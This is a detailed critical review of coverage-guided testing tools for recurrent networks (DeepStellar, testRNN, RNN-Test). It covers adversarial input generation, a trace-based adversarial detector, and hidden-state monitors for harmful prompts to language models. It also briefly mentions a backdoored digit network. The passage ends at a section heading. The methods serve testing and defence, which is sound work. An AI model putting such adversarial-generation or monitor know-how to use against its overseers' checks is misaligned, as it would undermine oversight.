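Du and colleagues tested the loop on an LSTM and a GRU, with 98.66% and 98.61% accuracy on unseen digits. They started from 100 images that both networks classified correctly and used the 3-by-10 grid. They compared four strategies: guidance by state coverage, guidance by transition coverage, random testing, and DeepTest, a 2018 tool that unfolds the network and maximises neuron coverage. Each strategy ran for six hours, and the results are averages over five runs.

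| Network | Strategy | State coverage | Transition coverage | Unique adversarial inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Seeds only | 54.59% | 15.13% | – |
| LSTM | State guidance | 97.78% | 53.43% | 87,596 |
| LSTM | Transition guidance | 97.78% | 96.43% | 41,614 |
| LSTM | Random | 86.23% | 73.88% | 2,219 |
| LSTM | DeepTest | 65.35% | 26.23% | 300 |
| GRU | Seeds only | 63.20% | 14.42% | – |
| GRU | State guidance | 95.87% | 42.80% | 69,777 |
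| GRU | Transition guidance | 96.04% | 93.89% | 35,228 |
| GRU | Random | 88.78% | 71.82% | 19,738 |
| GRU | DeepTest | 68.98% | 21.32% | 244 |

Both kinds of guidance found more failures than random testing, and state guidance found the most. Transition guidance found only about half as many failures as state guidance, even though it matched or slightly exceeded it on state coverage and covered far more transitions. Random testing also covered more transitions than state guidance, but on the LSTM it found only about a fortieth as many failures.

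Du and colleagues suggest that covering more new states could help generate adversarial inputs. That cannot explain the difference between the two kinds of guidance on the LSTM, where both reached the same state coverage.

Queue size may better explain why state guidance found more failures. Under state guidance, an input joins the queue only if it reaches at least one new cell. The seeds visit about 345 of the LSTM's 632 familiar cells, and the state-guided runs ended at about 618, so the queue can have gained at most 273 inputs. Together with the seeds, that makes at most 373 parents for 87,596 failures, or at least 235 failures per parent on average. Transition guidance has thousands of moves to cover, so its queue could have grown to about 5,100 inputs, with as few as eight failures each. A tool with a short queue reuses the same parents more often, and if some of them lie close to the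 boundary between two digits, a large share of their mutants will fail. State guidance would then find more failures by searching a smaller area more intensively.

Du and colleagues do not define "unique". If it means only that no two images are identical, the same 7 rotated by 10 degrees and by 11 degrees would count as two unique failures. A developer fixing the network would care more about the number of distinct weaknesses, which the experiment did not measure.

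State guidance found 39 times as many failures as random testing on the LSTM but only 3.5 times as many on the GRU, mostly because random testing found nine times as many on the GRU as on the LSTM. Nobody has explained this difference, and the reported averages don't include any measure of how much the five runs varied. In their companion paper, Du and colleagues put the advantage over random testing at "3 to 40 times", but this range fits only state guidance, since transition guidance found only 1.8 times as many failures as random testing on the GRU.

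DeepTest did worst by a wide margin. The main objection to unfolding, that it works poorly on inputs of different lengths, cannot explain this because all the digit images are the same size. Some other difference between the tools must be responsible, possibly speed. The results do not include how many mutants each strategy tried in its six hours, so we cannot calculate an adversary rate or tell whether a strategy did better because it searched more effectively or because it ran faster.

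### Limits on the transformations

These counts are valid only if the mutants still show the same digit as their seeds. DeepCruiser and DeepStellar both use restrictions on the transformations that are meant to ensure this, but neither checks the mutants afterwards.

DeepCruiser's rules are the more explicit. It has eight ways to alter a recording, and Du and colleagues group them by what they affect:

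- volume: changing the loudness, or filtering out high or low frequencies
- speed: changing the tempo or the pitch
- clearness: adding white noise
- none of these: trimming silence, or evening out loud and quiet passages

DeepStellar's designers set the strength of each transformation so that, in their judgement, a single one does not impair a listener's understanding. To keep distortions from accumulating, the tool may alter volume, speed and clearness at most once each between a seed and any of its descendants. A frequency filter counts as a volume alteration, so the tool cannot apply one after changing the loudness, but it can still speed up the recording and add noise.

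This rule is sensible and addresses the drift shown by the rotating 6. But it allows a recording to be quieter, faster and noisier than the seed all at once, and the combination may not be harmless even if each change is harmless alone. No listeners took part in the study. Du and colleagues checked by hand that their 100 seed recordings were high quality, but acknowledge that the tool may still report false failures, especially when the original recording is poor.

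DeepCruiser's results are hard to interpret because no listeners judged the recordings. A recording fails if its word error rate exceeds a threshold, but the paper does not give the threshold's value. The word error rate is the number of wrongly inserted, missing and substituted words, divided by the number of words actually spoken. In runs of 12 hours, the tool raised state coverage from 26.1% to 43.2% on a grid with 10 intervals per dimension and from 5.5% to 28.4% on one with 100, and the finer grids produced recordings with higher average error rates. Du and colleagues take this as a sign that finer grids reveal more defects. But error rates would also rise if the finer grids led the tool to produce more heavily distorted recordings, which people would find harder to understand too. Du and colleagues also did not run the tool without coverage guidance for comparison.

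Du and colleagues write that they chose "conservative parameters" for DeepStellar so that the changes would be slight and imperceptible, and that the adversarial samples are "not perceptible by human". They give no evidence for either statement. Neither the paper nor its supplementary material reports a test in which people looked at the images or listened to the recordings.

Also, the two statements describe samples that the team prepared separately for other experiments, not the 87,596 failures. The team made some of these samples with mild transformations such as rotation, scaling and noise, and others with standard attack tools. The claim about the six-hour runs is weaker. It is that the mutation strategy should preserve the label, so that the image keeps the same meaning for a person. That strategy comes from an earlier tool by an overlapping group. In *DeepHunter*, Xie, Ma and colleagues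 (2019) report that up to 98% of the tests it produced were valid and had the same meaning as the seed.

Even if 98% of DeepStellar's mutants still showed the original digit, a much smaller share of the recorded failures could be genuine. Suppose the tool makes 10,000 mutants, of which 200 no longer show the original digit, and the network misclassifies 2% of the other 9,800. That gives 196 genuine failures. The network's answer for the 200 spoiled images will probably differ from the seed's label in most cases, so around half of the recorded failures would be false. Because the loop keeps only mutants whose answer differs from the seed's label, spoiled images make up a much larger share of the failures developers read than of all the mutants.

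Checking the failures would have taken little work. If people had labelled a random sample of 400, their labels would have given the share of false failures to within about five percentage points. The LSTM's output differed from the seed's label on 87,596 images, but without this check the number of actual defects is unknown.

### Trace similarity and the detector

The grid has a second use. DeepStellar measures how similarly the network processes two inputs by comparing the cells they visit:

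similarity = (cells visited by both) / (cells visited by either)

In the small example, the test traces 3 → 2 → 3 and 3 → 4 → 5 visit four different cells between them and share only cell 3, so their similarity is 0.25. A second version compares moves instead of cells and gives the two traces a similarity of zero. Du and colleagues compared recordings of "this book is about science" and "this book is about literature" on a speech recogniser and obtained 0.71 for cells and 0.64 for moves. Both versions ignore repetition, so they treat a trace that goes round a loop of cells once as identical to one that goes round ten times.

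DeepStellar tested whether the measure responds to errors by making 10,000 mildly perturbed recordings and comparing each with its seed. Transcripts tended to differ more when the traces were less similar, but the relationship was moderate at best, with a rank correlation of −0.54 for one version of the recogniser and −0.62 for the other, where −1 would be perfect. On the finest grid, the correlation for the first version was only −0.06.

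The detector applies this to inputs that arrive while a system is in use. It has no seed to compare them with, so it uses the network's prediction to choose references. Du and colleagues reason that if a network labels a doctored picture of a panda "gorilla", the picture's trace should differ from those of real gorilla pictures. For a digit, the references are 50 training images of the predicted class. For speech, a text-to-speech engine generates the reference audio from the network's transcript. The detector averages the similarity between the new input's trace and the reference traces, and a simple classifier, trained on known adversarial and normal inputs, decides whether the average is suspiciously low.

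For the digits, Du and colleagues generated 9,000 adversarial images with each of three standard gradient-based attacks and added an equal number of ordinary images. They used 70% for training and the rest for testing. For speech, they used a targeted attack that alters a recording so that the model transcribes it as a chosen command. Producing 1,100 such recordings, from 100 seeds and 11 commands, took 12 days on four graphics processors.

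The best results were areas under the ROC curve of 89.26% for speech and 96.63% for digits, the same measure of ranking as the 0.742 for *AEON*'s validator. The team calls these figures accuracy, but accuracy is the share of inputs that a detector classifies correctly at a fixed threshold, and it depends on how common attacks are. If one input in 1,000 is adversarial and the threshold wrongly flags 5% of ordinary inputs, there will be about 50 false alarms for every attack, even if the area under the curve is high.

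The best results also depend on the choice of grid. For speech, Du and colleagues tried 13 grids with both versions of the similarity measure, and 13 of the 26 combinations scored about 50%, or chance level. Most of these used fine grids, whose cells are probably so small that no two recordings share any, which makes every similarity zero. The digit LSTM was less sensitive, with scores between about 73% and 97%. Choosing the highest of many scores on the same test data somewhat overstates how well that combination would do on new data.

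The set-up may also partly explain the speech result. The attack turns a recording of one sentence into a different command, and the reference is a synthetic voice speaking that command. If the command is much shorter than the original sentence, the difference in length between the two recordings could alone reduce the overlap. The same 100 seed recordings also appear in both the training and the test data, though with different commands.

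### Why detection does not confirm faithfulness

The detector runs automatically and responds to very small changes, but it cannot validate mutants. A mutant is faithful if a person would give it the same label as its seed. The detector instead checks whether the network processed an input in an unusual way, by comparing it with other inputs that have the same predicted label, and its calculation does not use the seed.

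Suppose noise turns an image of a 3 into a grey smear, and the network labels it 8. The trace is probably very different from that of a real 8, so the detector flags the image as adversarial. A tester who treated the flag as confirmation would report a defect, even though the image no longer shows a digit and so has no correct label.

The rotated 6 is the reverse case. Once it really looks like a 9 and the network labels it 9, its trace should resemble those of other 9s, and the detector will probably accept it. The detector could be useful here, because a recorded failure with an ordinary trace might be a false alarm. But the input might also be a real 6 for which every hidden state looks like that of a 9, which would be a serious defect. We cannot use the trace to distinguish these cases, because it comes from the network under test. Wei and Zou's check on altered sentences had the same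 flaw.

Comparing the mutant's trace with its seed's would not help either. A low similarity means that the network reacted strongly to the change, which could be because the change was large or because the network is fragile.

### From recurrent networks to language models

Later researchers have applied the same construction to large language models, mainly for monitoring rather than generating tests. *LUNA* (2023) reduces a model's hidden states by principal component analysis, divides them into a grid or clusters, and builds a Markov chain from the result. *PoLLMgraph* (2024) uses nearly the same steps to study hallucination, in which a model produces false statements.

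Wei, Wu and Sun (2025), in *ReGA*, credit DeepStellar as a forerunner but argue that such models do not work well on networks of this size, and that *LUNA* needs anywhere from hundreds to millions of abstract states to be effective. They therefore model only the part of the hidden state that concerns safety. They record the middle layer of a language model while it processes safe and harmful text, keep the few dozen directions in which these states vary most, group the states into clusters and build the chain from the clusters. The resulting monitor separates harmful prompts from safe ones with an area under the curve of 0.975, and harmful conversations from safe ones with 0.985.

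*ReGA* also has an easier labelling problem than DeepStellar. Whether a prompt asks for something harmful does not depend on the model's response, so people can label the prompts before the monitor processes any hidden states. DeepStellar's "adversarial" examples are adversarial only if each altered image or recording kept its seed's label, and the team relied on the transformations and attack tools to preserve those labels.

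## testRNN: mutation guided by LSTM gates, checked by distance from the seed

testRNN, a tool built for LSTMs, bases one coverage measure on the forget gate and two on how the hidden state changes over time. DeepStellar tracks how the hidden state changes but not the gates that update it. testRNN also has an explicit limit, which DeepStellar lacks, on how far a failing mutant may be from its seed. *Test Metrics for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) describes the method. Huang and colleagues published a revised version in a journal under a new title in 2022.

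### Coverage from gates and hidden states

Gates and hidden states are vectors, so testRNN first condenses each one to a number or two per step. For the forget gate it takes the average of the entries. For the hidden state, the early version that Huang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *testRNN*, describe adds up the positive and negative entries separately. Call these sums ξₜ⁺ and ξₜ⁻. The change from one step to the next is

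Δξₜ = |ξₜ⁺ − ξₜ₋₁⁺| + |ξₜ⁻ − ξₜ₋₁⁻|

Suppose the hidden state moves from (0.5, −0.2, 0.3, −0.4) to (0.1, −0.2, 0.6, −0.1). The positive sum falls from 0.8 to 0.7 and the negative sum rises from −0.6 to −0.3, so the change is 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4.

The tool computes three measures from these numbers:

- **Boundary coverage** is the share of time steps at which at least one test pushes the average forget-gate value above a threshold, 0.8 in the main experiments. A high value means that the LSTM is keeping nearly all of its memory.
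- **Step-wise coverage** is the share of time steps at which at least one test changes the hidden state by more than a threshold, which is 0.6 after rescaling.
- **Temporal coverage** is the share of all possible patterns over a longer stretch of steps that the suite has produced.

The digit LSTM processes an image one row per step, and testRNN examines steps 4 to 24 because the outer rows are usually blank. Boundary coverage and step-wise coverage therefore have 21 conditions each.

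Temporal coverage uses a standard method to turn a curve into a short string of symbols. An example of such a curve is the sequence of ten hidden-state values 1, 1, 2, 4, 5, 7, 6, 6, 3, 5.

1. Cut the curve into five equal segments and average each one. This gives 1, 3, 6, 6, 4.
2. Normalise the averages. If they have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2 in the training data, the result is −1.5, −0.5, 1, 1, 0.
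3. Replace each number with one of three symbols. The usual cuts are at −0.43 and 0.43, which make the symbols equally common in normally distributed data. With *a* for low, *b* for middle and *c* for high, the curve becomes *aaccb*.

Each of the five segments has three choices, giving 3⁵ = 243 patterns to cover. The normalisation has to use the training data as a whole, because one of testRNN's suites later covered all 243. That would be impossible if the tool normalised each curve by its own mean, since no curve could then be low throughout or high throughout.

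Condensing the hidden state this way loses a lot of information. If it moves from (0.5, −0.2, 0.3, −0.4) to (0.3, −0.4, 0.5, −0.2), every entry has changed but both sums are the same, so testRNN records no change. The advantage is that the number of conditions does not depend on the size of the network. *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026) examines which coverage measures are practical for very large models, and lists NLC as one whose memory use grows with the square of the number of neurons in a layer. testRNN's measures scale poorly with the number of segments instead, because each extra segment triples the number of patterns.

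Conditions attached to a time step also suit some inputs better than others. Row 12 of a digit image is always near the middle of the digit, but the 450th position in a review could hold any word. Huang and colleagues counted how often 2,000 tests met each condition. On digits, the counts followed a clear pattern, with the LSTM discarding the blank rows at the top, reacting strongly once the digit began, and changing little near the bottom. On reviews, the tests met the conditions more or less at random. Covering step 450 in a review therefore reveals little about what kind of language the suite has tested.

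The measures respond to variety in the inputs. When Huang and colleagues made 5,000 tests from 100 seeds, boundary coverage was 10% with seeds of a single digit and 95% with seeds from all ten. Ordinary neuron coverage was already 93% with one digit. They also tried a network with a backdoor, which had been trained to give a chosen answer whenever a small patch of pixels appeared. For one digit, images with the patch raised step-wise coverage from 18% to 25%, while clean test images did not raise it. Boundary coverage did not change for any of the three digits they report.

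### Random mutation and the genetic search

With random mutation, the tool picks an input from the suite and alters it without aiming at anything in particular. Some conditions are hard to reach this way, so testRNN also has a targeted mode, a genetic search that keeps the most promising mutants and mutates them again:

1. Pick a condition that no test has met, and start from the existing test that comes closest to meeting it.
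2. Rank the current candidates by their distance from the condition and keep the best few.
3. Make several random mutants of each, and keep the parents as candidates too.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a candidate meets the condition or the search reaches its limit.

For boundary coverage, the distance is 0.8, the threshold, minus the average forget-gate value at the chosen step. For temporal coverage, the tool adds up how far each segment is from the range of the symbol it should have. Suppose the target is *bbccb* and the closest test is the *aaccb* curve above. Its first two values, −1.5 and −0.5, are 1.07 and 0.07 below the bottom of the *b* range, and the other three are already in range, so the distance is 1.14. The search then favours mutants that raise the start of the curve.

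Genetic searches usually also combine parts of two parents. testRNN leaves this out because half of one review joined to half of another may not make sense.

The search does not need gradients, and it targets new internal behaviour rather than wrong answers. Any failures it finds are a by-product, so it relies on the same unproven link between coverage and errors as DeepStellar does.

The early version of testRNN deliberately did not search for coverage. Huang and colleagues wrote that test generation should avoid using coverage measures as targets, to prevent "gaming against criteria", and cited a 1994 recommendation from ordinary software testing. The revised tool does optimise coverage directly, so a score of 100% is weaker evidence of a thorough test suite than it would be if the tests had been chosen for other reasons.

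### The distance-based oracle

A mutant x′ of a seed x fails the test if both of these hold:

‖x − x′‖₂ ≤ r  and  φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)

Here φ is the network's classification, r is a radius fixed for each model, and the distance is Euclidean. Huang and colleagues chose the radii themselves and did not test whether people notice changes within them.

A mutant outside the radius cannot count as a failure, however the network classifies it. The published algorithm still adds it to the test suite, where it can raise coverage and counts in the denominator of the adversary rate. Some of the reported coverage may therefore come from inputs that could not have failed. The early version treated only mutants inside the radius as valid.

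The pseudocode compares the mutant's class with its parent's, whereas the prose compares it with the seed's. The pseudocode can therefore fail a correct answer or pass a wrong one. For example, if the seed is a 7 and the network has misclassified the parent as a 1, a mutant that it also misclassifies as a 1 passes. This could happen often, because the tool prioritizes inputs likely to trigger errors, so misclassified mutants may well become parents.

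A later guide, *Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks* (Berthier, Sun and colleagues, 2021), describes comparing a mutant with a nearby input that the network is known to classify correctly. This is closer to the prose, and it sensibly requires the original classification to be correct. Without that requirement, a correctly classified mutant of a misclassified seed would count as a "failure". It is unclear which rule produced the published counts.

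### Noise, edited reviews and rewritten molecules

For digits and videos, testRNN adds Gaussian noise, which shifts each pixel by a random amount, and keeps the pixel values within the allowed range. In the video experiments, it adds the noise to the frames before a separate convolutional network turns them into features for the LSTM. Faint enough noise preserves the label, but enough noise makes any digit unreadable, so the radius around the seed is the only safeguard against a changed label for these inputs.

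For film reviews, the tool uses the four operations from Wei and Zou's toolkit. Huang and colleagues write that the mutated paragraphs are always valid and that all four operations preserve meaning. Neither claim holds in general. Random deletion can remove a "not", and the other operations have weaknesses of their own:

- Synonym replacement fails when a word has several senses. "Funny" can mean amusing or odd, so replacing it with "peculiar" may turn praise for a comedy into a complaint.
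- Random swapping keeps every word and can still reverse the meaning. "The film was good, not bad" becomes "The film was bad, not good".
- Random insertion usually does less harm to the meaning, but a synonym dropped in at a random place often breaks the grammar.

Most mutants of a long review probably keep their label, but as with DeepStellar's digits, a few that don't could account for many of the failures. Random mutation produced 308 failures in 10,000 tests. If 1% of the mutants had really changed sentiment and the network had classified them by their new sentiment, about a third of the failures would be false.

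Huang and colleagues also argue that their reviews are more natural than those from a gradient attack, which replaces the most influential words and tends to make the text hard to read. This is plausible, given what Papernot and colleagues' attack did to "I wouldn't rent this one". However, Huang and colleagues' evidence is two example reviews that they judged themselves.

The molecule test is much better founded. The network takes a molecule in SMILES, a notation that writes atoms and bonds as a line of text, and predicts its lipophilicity, which is how readily it dissolves in fat rather than water. One molecule can have many spellings. For example, CCO and OCC both stand for ethanol. testRNN converts the text into a table of atoms, shuffles their order and converts it back. The new text still describes the same molecule, so the test needs no radius and nobody has to check the mutants.

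This is the only one of the four domains in which the mutation itself guarantees that the label stays the same. The two strings are visibly different, so the guarantee does not depend on imperceptibility, but a chemist would still want the same prediction for both.

Failures are harder to define for the lipophilicity network because it predicts a number, while the oracle is defined for classes and its description doesn't specify how far the number must move. The network's typical error on unseen molecules is 0.63, so a shift of 0.01 between two spellings of the same molecule would hardly matter, while a shift of 2 would be serious. Both are inconsistencies, but the number of failures depends on the threshold.

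A developer could also remove this weakness without retraining the network, by first converting every molecule to one standard spelling. A high failure rate on respelled molecules may therefore be better evidence of a missing preparation step than of what the network has learned about chemistry.

### Random against targeted mutation

Huang and colleagues compared random and targeted mutation on all four models, starting from 200 training inputs each time. The figures are averages over five runs, with random mutation listed first.

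| Inputs | Tests | Adversarial inputs | Seeds with a failure | Boundary coverage | Temporal coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 10,000 | 226 → 244 | 18 → 32 | 57% → 100% | 66% → 79% |
| Reviews | 10,000 | 308 → 367 | 88 → 97 | 84% → 100% | 77% → 82% |
| Molecules | 2,000 | 812 → 834 | 190 → 194 | 95% → 100% | 91% → 95% |
| Videos | 10,000 | 3,613 → 4,201 | 112 → 156 | 82% → 100% | 31% → 66% |

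The testRNN paper concludes that its coverage measures are strong at finding bugs, but the digit results offer little support for this. Boundary coverage rose from 57% to 100%, while the adversary rate rose only from 2.26% to 2.44%. That difference of 18 failures could easily be chance, especially since failures come in clusters, with each affected seed producing between 12 and 13 of them under random mutation. The average perturbation was also about a quarter larger under targeted mutation, which would by itself cause more errors.

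The reviews make a somewhat better case. Failures rose by 19% while the average perturbation shrank, so larger changes can't be the explanation.

The number of seeds with at least one failure is probably the more useful figure. On digits it rose from 18 to 32, a far bigger gain than you would expect from the total count. Targeted mutation seems to spread failures over more seeds, as a tester would want. The paper calls these "unique" adversarial inputs and, unlike the DeepStellar paper, defines the term.

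The number of affected seeds is also a flawed measure, because it grows with the number of tests. Huang and colleagues propose using it together with the adversary rate to decide which of two models is more robust, and they generate tests for each model until temporal coverage reaches the same level. For reviews, the first model needed 5,841 tests and failed 3.9% of them, with failures on 138 seeds. The second needed 1,575 tests and failed 4.7%, with failures on 68 seeds. The first model has the better rate but the worse seed count, though it also had nearly four times as many tests in which to fail.

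Berthier and colleagues describe a run of the tool on small pictures of clothing. In under ten minutes it made 10,000 tests, of which 1,606 were adversarial. These came from only 51 seeds, or about 31 per seed. The log could mislead users, because after 2,000 tests it shows a message that all test requirements are satisfied, although boundary coverage is 33% and step-wise coverage is 24%. Berthier and colleagues also present the run as an example of the genetic search, but the command selects random mutation.

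### A radius smaller than the average perturbation

The published distances do not fit together. The radius is 0.01 for digits, 0.05 for reviews and 0.1 for videos. Every adversarial input must lie within the radius, so the average distance of the adversarial inputs cannot exceed it. Yet the same results that give the failure counts above also give these averages:

| Inputs | Stated radius | Average, random mutation | Average, targeted mutation |
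|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.01 | 1.180 | 1.497 |
| Reviews | 0.05 | 0.136 | 0.103 |
| Videos | 0.1 | 1.031 | 1.251 |

For digits, the average is more than 100 times the allowed radius. Another table in the paper gives average perturbations of 0.006 for digits, which would be within that radius. The paper most likely uses more than one scale without saying so.

The averages above could be based on pixel values from 0 to 255, and the radius on values from 0 to 1. Dividing 1.180 and 1.497 by 255 gives 0.0046 and 0.0059, both below 0.01. But the average change per pixel would then be about a twentieth of one grey level, and random noise that faint is unlikely to change the network's answer for 32 seeds out of 200.

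The radius may instead limit the mean squared difference per pixel. With 784 pixels, a limit of 0.01 would then correspond to a Euclidean distance of √7.84 = 2.8, well above the averages of 1.180 and 1.497. This seems more plausible for digits, but it contradicts the paper's statement that the radius is Euclidean.

If 0.01 is a Euclidean distance between images with pixel values from 0 to 1, noise spread evenly over the image shifts each pixel by less than a tenth of a grey level. Nobody could see that change, so calling the mutants imperceptible would be justified. If 0.01 is a mean squared difference, pixels can shift by about 25 grey levels out of 255. The grain would be visible but the digit would normally still be readable, so this threshold would support only label preservation.

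Neither reading helps with the reviews, because the distance there is not Euclidean. Huang and colleagues instead use a setting from Wei and Zou's toolkit that controls roughly what share of the words each operation changes. A value of 0.05 means about 10 words in a 200-word review, and the reported average of 0.136 means about 27. Perhaps the tool applies the limit to each mutation separately, and the changes add up over two or three generations. If so, the oracle allows the gradual drift from the seed that the radius is supposed to prevent.

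The documentation doesn't make the scale of the radius clear. Huang and colleagues call the radius configurable and plot the number of adversarial examples against it. But the repository's guide, *Coverage-Guided Testing of Long Short-Term Memory (LSTM) Networks*, lists options for the model, the number of tests, the coverage thresholds and the time steps, and none for the radius or its scale. The command options in the tutorial by Berthier and colleagues don't include the radius either. Anyone using the tool should therefore check how the code computes distance before trusting an adversary rate.

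### Measuring the diversity of failures

A suite whose failures are all alike is of limited use, so Huang and colleagues also measure diversity. They admit that no single accurate measure may exist and use three stand-ins: how many classes the tests belong to, how much coverage they achieve, and how widely the mutants of one seed are spread around it. For the last they use the angles between perturbations. For n mutants of seed x₀,

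Diversity = −(1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ cos(xᵢ − x₀, xⱼ − x₀)

The cosine is 1 when two perturbations point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. If all mutants lie in the same direction from the seed, diversity is −1. Two mutants at right angles score −0.5, and two in opposite directions score 0. The highest possible score is 0 because the double sum can never be negative, although the paper gives the range as −1 to 1.

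On two seeds, both digits, testRNN's adversarial inputs scored −0.277 and −0.289, DeepStellar's scored −0.468 and −0.438, and those from a gradient attack scored −0.598 and −0.556. A gradient attack is bound to score badly on this measure because it keeps moving the input in roughly the direction that raises the error fastest.

testRNN's score is less impressive when compared with plain noise. Most of a digit image is black, and a black pixel can only get brighter, so even independent noise patterns have something in common. For an entirely black image and a large number of mutants, the expected score is about −0.32. testRNN's results are close to this, so its diversity may come from the Gaussian noise and owe little to the coverage measures.

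The angles between pixel changes are also a doubtful guide to whether inputs expose different kinds of defect. A thousand noise patterns change the pixels in different directions but may all reveal the same sensitivity to noise. Rotating a digit by 5 degrees and by 10 degrees changes many of the same pixels, which lowers the score, though rotation may expose a weakness that noise would not.

Input domain coverage, a newer approach, describes inputs by their features instead of their pixels. It trains a separate network to compress each input into a few features, then counts how many combinations of those features the test suite contains. A slanted 7 and a thick 7 would count as different tests even if their pixel changes overlapped. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026), a critical review of a coverage measure for ordinary networks, describes the method and reports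 that its results correlate strongly with the number of faults found.

### testRNN against DeepStellar

Huang and colleagues ran DeepStellar and testRNN on an LSTM that classifies digits, generating 100,000 tests from 100 seeds with each tool. DeepStellar found 1,588 adversarial inputs with state guidance and 1,661 with transition guidance. testRNN found 1,778 with random mutation and 1,830 with targeted mutation. Huang and colleagues take this as evidence that testRNN is better at exploring diverse behaviour and finding bugs.

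testRNN's lead is between 7% and 15%, and most of it was already there under random mutation. The genetic search added only 52 failures. Something other than the search must therefore explain most of the difference, and the obvious candidate is that the tools alter images in different ways. The results for DeepStellar also look nothing like its own team's, where state guidance found twice as many failures as transition guidance. Here it found slightly fewer.

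The oracle may also favour testRNN. On the two seeds used to measure diversity, DeepStellar's adversarial inputs were on average 0.012 and 0.010 from the seed, and testRNN's were 0.006. If these distances are on the same scale as the 0.01 radius, a typical DeepStellar failure on the first seed would be too far away to count under testRNN's rule. Huang and colleagues regard small perturbations as more realistic. This is debatable, because a slightly rotated digit is far from the original in pixel distance but looks more like real handwriting than a digit covered in faint noise.

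Each tool did best on its own coverage measures. testRNN's targeted mutation reached 100% on all three of its measures, while DeepStellar reached at most 82% for states and 63% for transitions. DeepStellar's two measures count only states and transitions that the training data have already produced, so all of them can be covered. Huang and colleagues' suggestion that some of DeepStellar's requirements may be impossible to satisfy therefore cannot be right for these measures. The totals behind the percentages also differ greatly. Boundary coverage on digits has 21 conditions, so 21 tests could be enough to complete it, whereas DeepStellar's own digit experiment had 632 states and 6,186 transitions to cover.

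The paper also argues that testRNN's measures are stricter than DeepStellar's. In theory, any suite should score at least as high on DeepStellar's state coverage as on boundary coverage. In the experiment, testRNN's targeted suite scored 78% on state coverage and 100% on boundary coverage, the opposite of the predicted order. Huang and colleagues warn that the theory assumes ideal settings for the thresholds and symbols.

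The last comparison scores each tool's tests on the other tool's measures. testRNN's tests covered 78% of DeepStellar's states and 64% of its transitions. DeepStellar's transition-guided tests covered only 10% of testRNN's boundary conditions, 24% of its step-wise conditions and 20% of its temporal patterns. This result is not decisive, because the 100 seeds alone covered more (14%, 38% and 24%), and adding tests to a suite cannot lower its coverage.

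The figures are probably low because Huang and colleagues first reduced the suites to minimal ones, removing every test not needed for the target measure. A suite cut down to serve DeepStellar's measures will naturally do badly on others, so the low figures do not show that DeepStellar's 100,000 tests missed the behaviour testRNN tests for. A fair comparison would score both full suites on both sets of measures and have people check a sample of the failures from each.

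## RNN-Test: gradient search for inconsistent internal states

testRNN alters inputs at random and uses the network's internal states only afterwards, to decide which mutants to develop further. RNN-Test uses the internal states to calculate the alteration itself. Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *RNN-Test*, aimed the tool mainly at networks that output a sequence instead of a label, such as language models and speech recognisers. (This is not the Guo who led the survey of coverage-guided testing.) These networks have no label to flip, so the tool needs a different goal for its search and a different test oracle.

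### Pushing the states apart

RNN-Test picks a time step t at random and looks for a change to the input that increases

Σₗ (hₜ₋₁ + cₜ − hₜ) + Σₖ eₖ

For each layer of the network, the first sum adds the previous hidden state and the current cell state, then subtracts the current hidden state. The second sum runs over a chosen number of state entries that no test has covered yet. The formula adds vectors, so the tool presumably sums their entries to get a single number. It then calculates the gradient of that number with respect to the input and changes the input in the direction that increases the number. For a network without a cell state, such as a GRU, the formula has no c term.

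In an LSTM, hₜ tends to rise with both hₜ₋₁ and cₜ. Raising hₜ₋₁ and cₜ while lowering hₜ goes against this tendency. Guo and colleagues expect the disturbance to spread through the network and cause unusual behaviour.

RNN-Test can only find unusual combinations of hidden and cell states, because every input passes through the same LSTM equations and none can break the dependence between the two. The easiest way to increase cₜ − hₜ is often to raise both. With a cell-state entry of 1.3 and an output gate of 0.5, the hidden state is 0.43 and the difference is 0.87. If the cell state rises to 2.3 and the gate stays the same, the hidden state rises to 0.49 and the difference to 1.81. With the gate fixed, raising the cell state increases the difference from any starting value, because o · tanh(c) never rises faster than c. The search may therefore mostly reward large cell states.

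The hₜ₋₁ term may have no effect on text. RNN-Test changes a single word in a text input, and the paper uses t for both that word's position and the step in the objective. If the two are the same, a network that reads from left to right computes hₜ₋₁ before it reaches the changed word, so the term's derivative with respect to that word is zero.

RNN-Test's search objective includes neither the network's output nor the correct answer, whereas the fast gradient sign method directly increases the training loss. The search can still find failures, but only experiments can show whether disturbing the states also disturbs the output.

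### Hidden-state and cell-state coverage

**Hidden-state coverage** is the share of hidden-state entries that have been the largest in their vector at least once. For example, if a layer's hidden state has four entries and the first test produces (0.5, −0.2, 0.3, −0.4) at some step, that test covers the first entry. If the next test produces (0.1, −0.2, 0.6, −0.1) at the same step, it covers the third entry and brings coverage at that step to 50%.

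Guo and colleagues argue that the largest entry probably decides which word the network predicts, but this is doubtful because the output layer takes a weighted sum of all the entries, and a strongly negative one can matter just as much. The measure is also very hard to raise. Barring ties, each input covers one entry per vector, so a 200-entry layer needs at least 200 inputs for full coverage, and 25 inputs can cover at most an eighth of it. Guo and colleagues report that the values were always very low.

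**Cell-state coverage** applies tanh to each cell-state entry, which puts it between −1 and 1, and divides that range into five sections. It then measures the share of entries that have fallen into each section. Most values lie near the middle, so the search picks entries close to one of the outer sections and tries to push them into it.

Neither measure needs the training data, which DeepStellar and testRNN both use to set their ranges.

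### From a gradient to a legal word

For speech, the tool adds the perturbation directly to the recording. For text, it has to turn the shifted embedding back into a real word, which it does by taking longer and longer steps:

1. Choose one word (or one character, for the spell checker) and take the gradient at its position.
2. Add the gradient to the word's embedding.
3. Find the dictionary word whose embedding is nearest to the result.
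4. If that is still the original word, repeat from step 2 with two times the gradient, then three times, up to a fixed maximum.
5. As soon as the nearest word is a different one, substitute it and stop.

Suppose embeddings have two numbers, the original word is at (0, 0) and the gradient is (0.2, 0.1). The dictionary also contains A at (1, 0.2), B at (−0.3, 0.1) and C at (3, 1.5). After one or two steps along the gradient, the nearest word is still the original. The third step reaches (0.6, 0.3), which is 0.67 from the original and 0.41 from A, so the tool substitutes A. B is closer to the original than A is, but it lies in the wrong direction, and C lies exactly along the gradient but is much further away. The 2016 algorithm, which compares only signs, would have rated A and C equally.

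Taking distance into account should favour replacements with related meanings but doesn't guarantee them, because the nearest word in the right direction can be far away where words are sparse. The procedure also stops at the first different word without checking its effect on the network.

### Results on three sequence models

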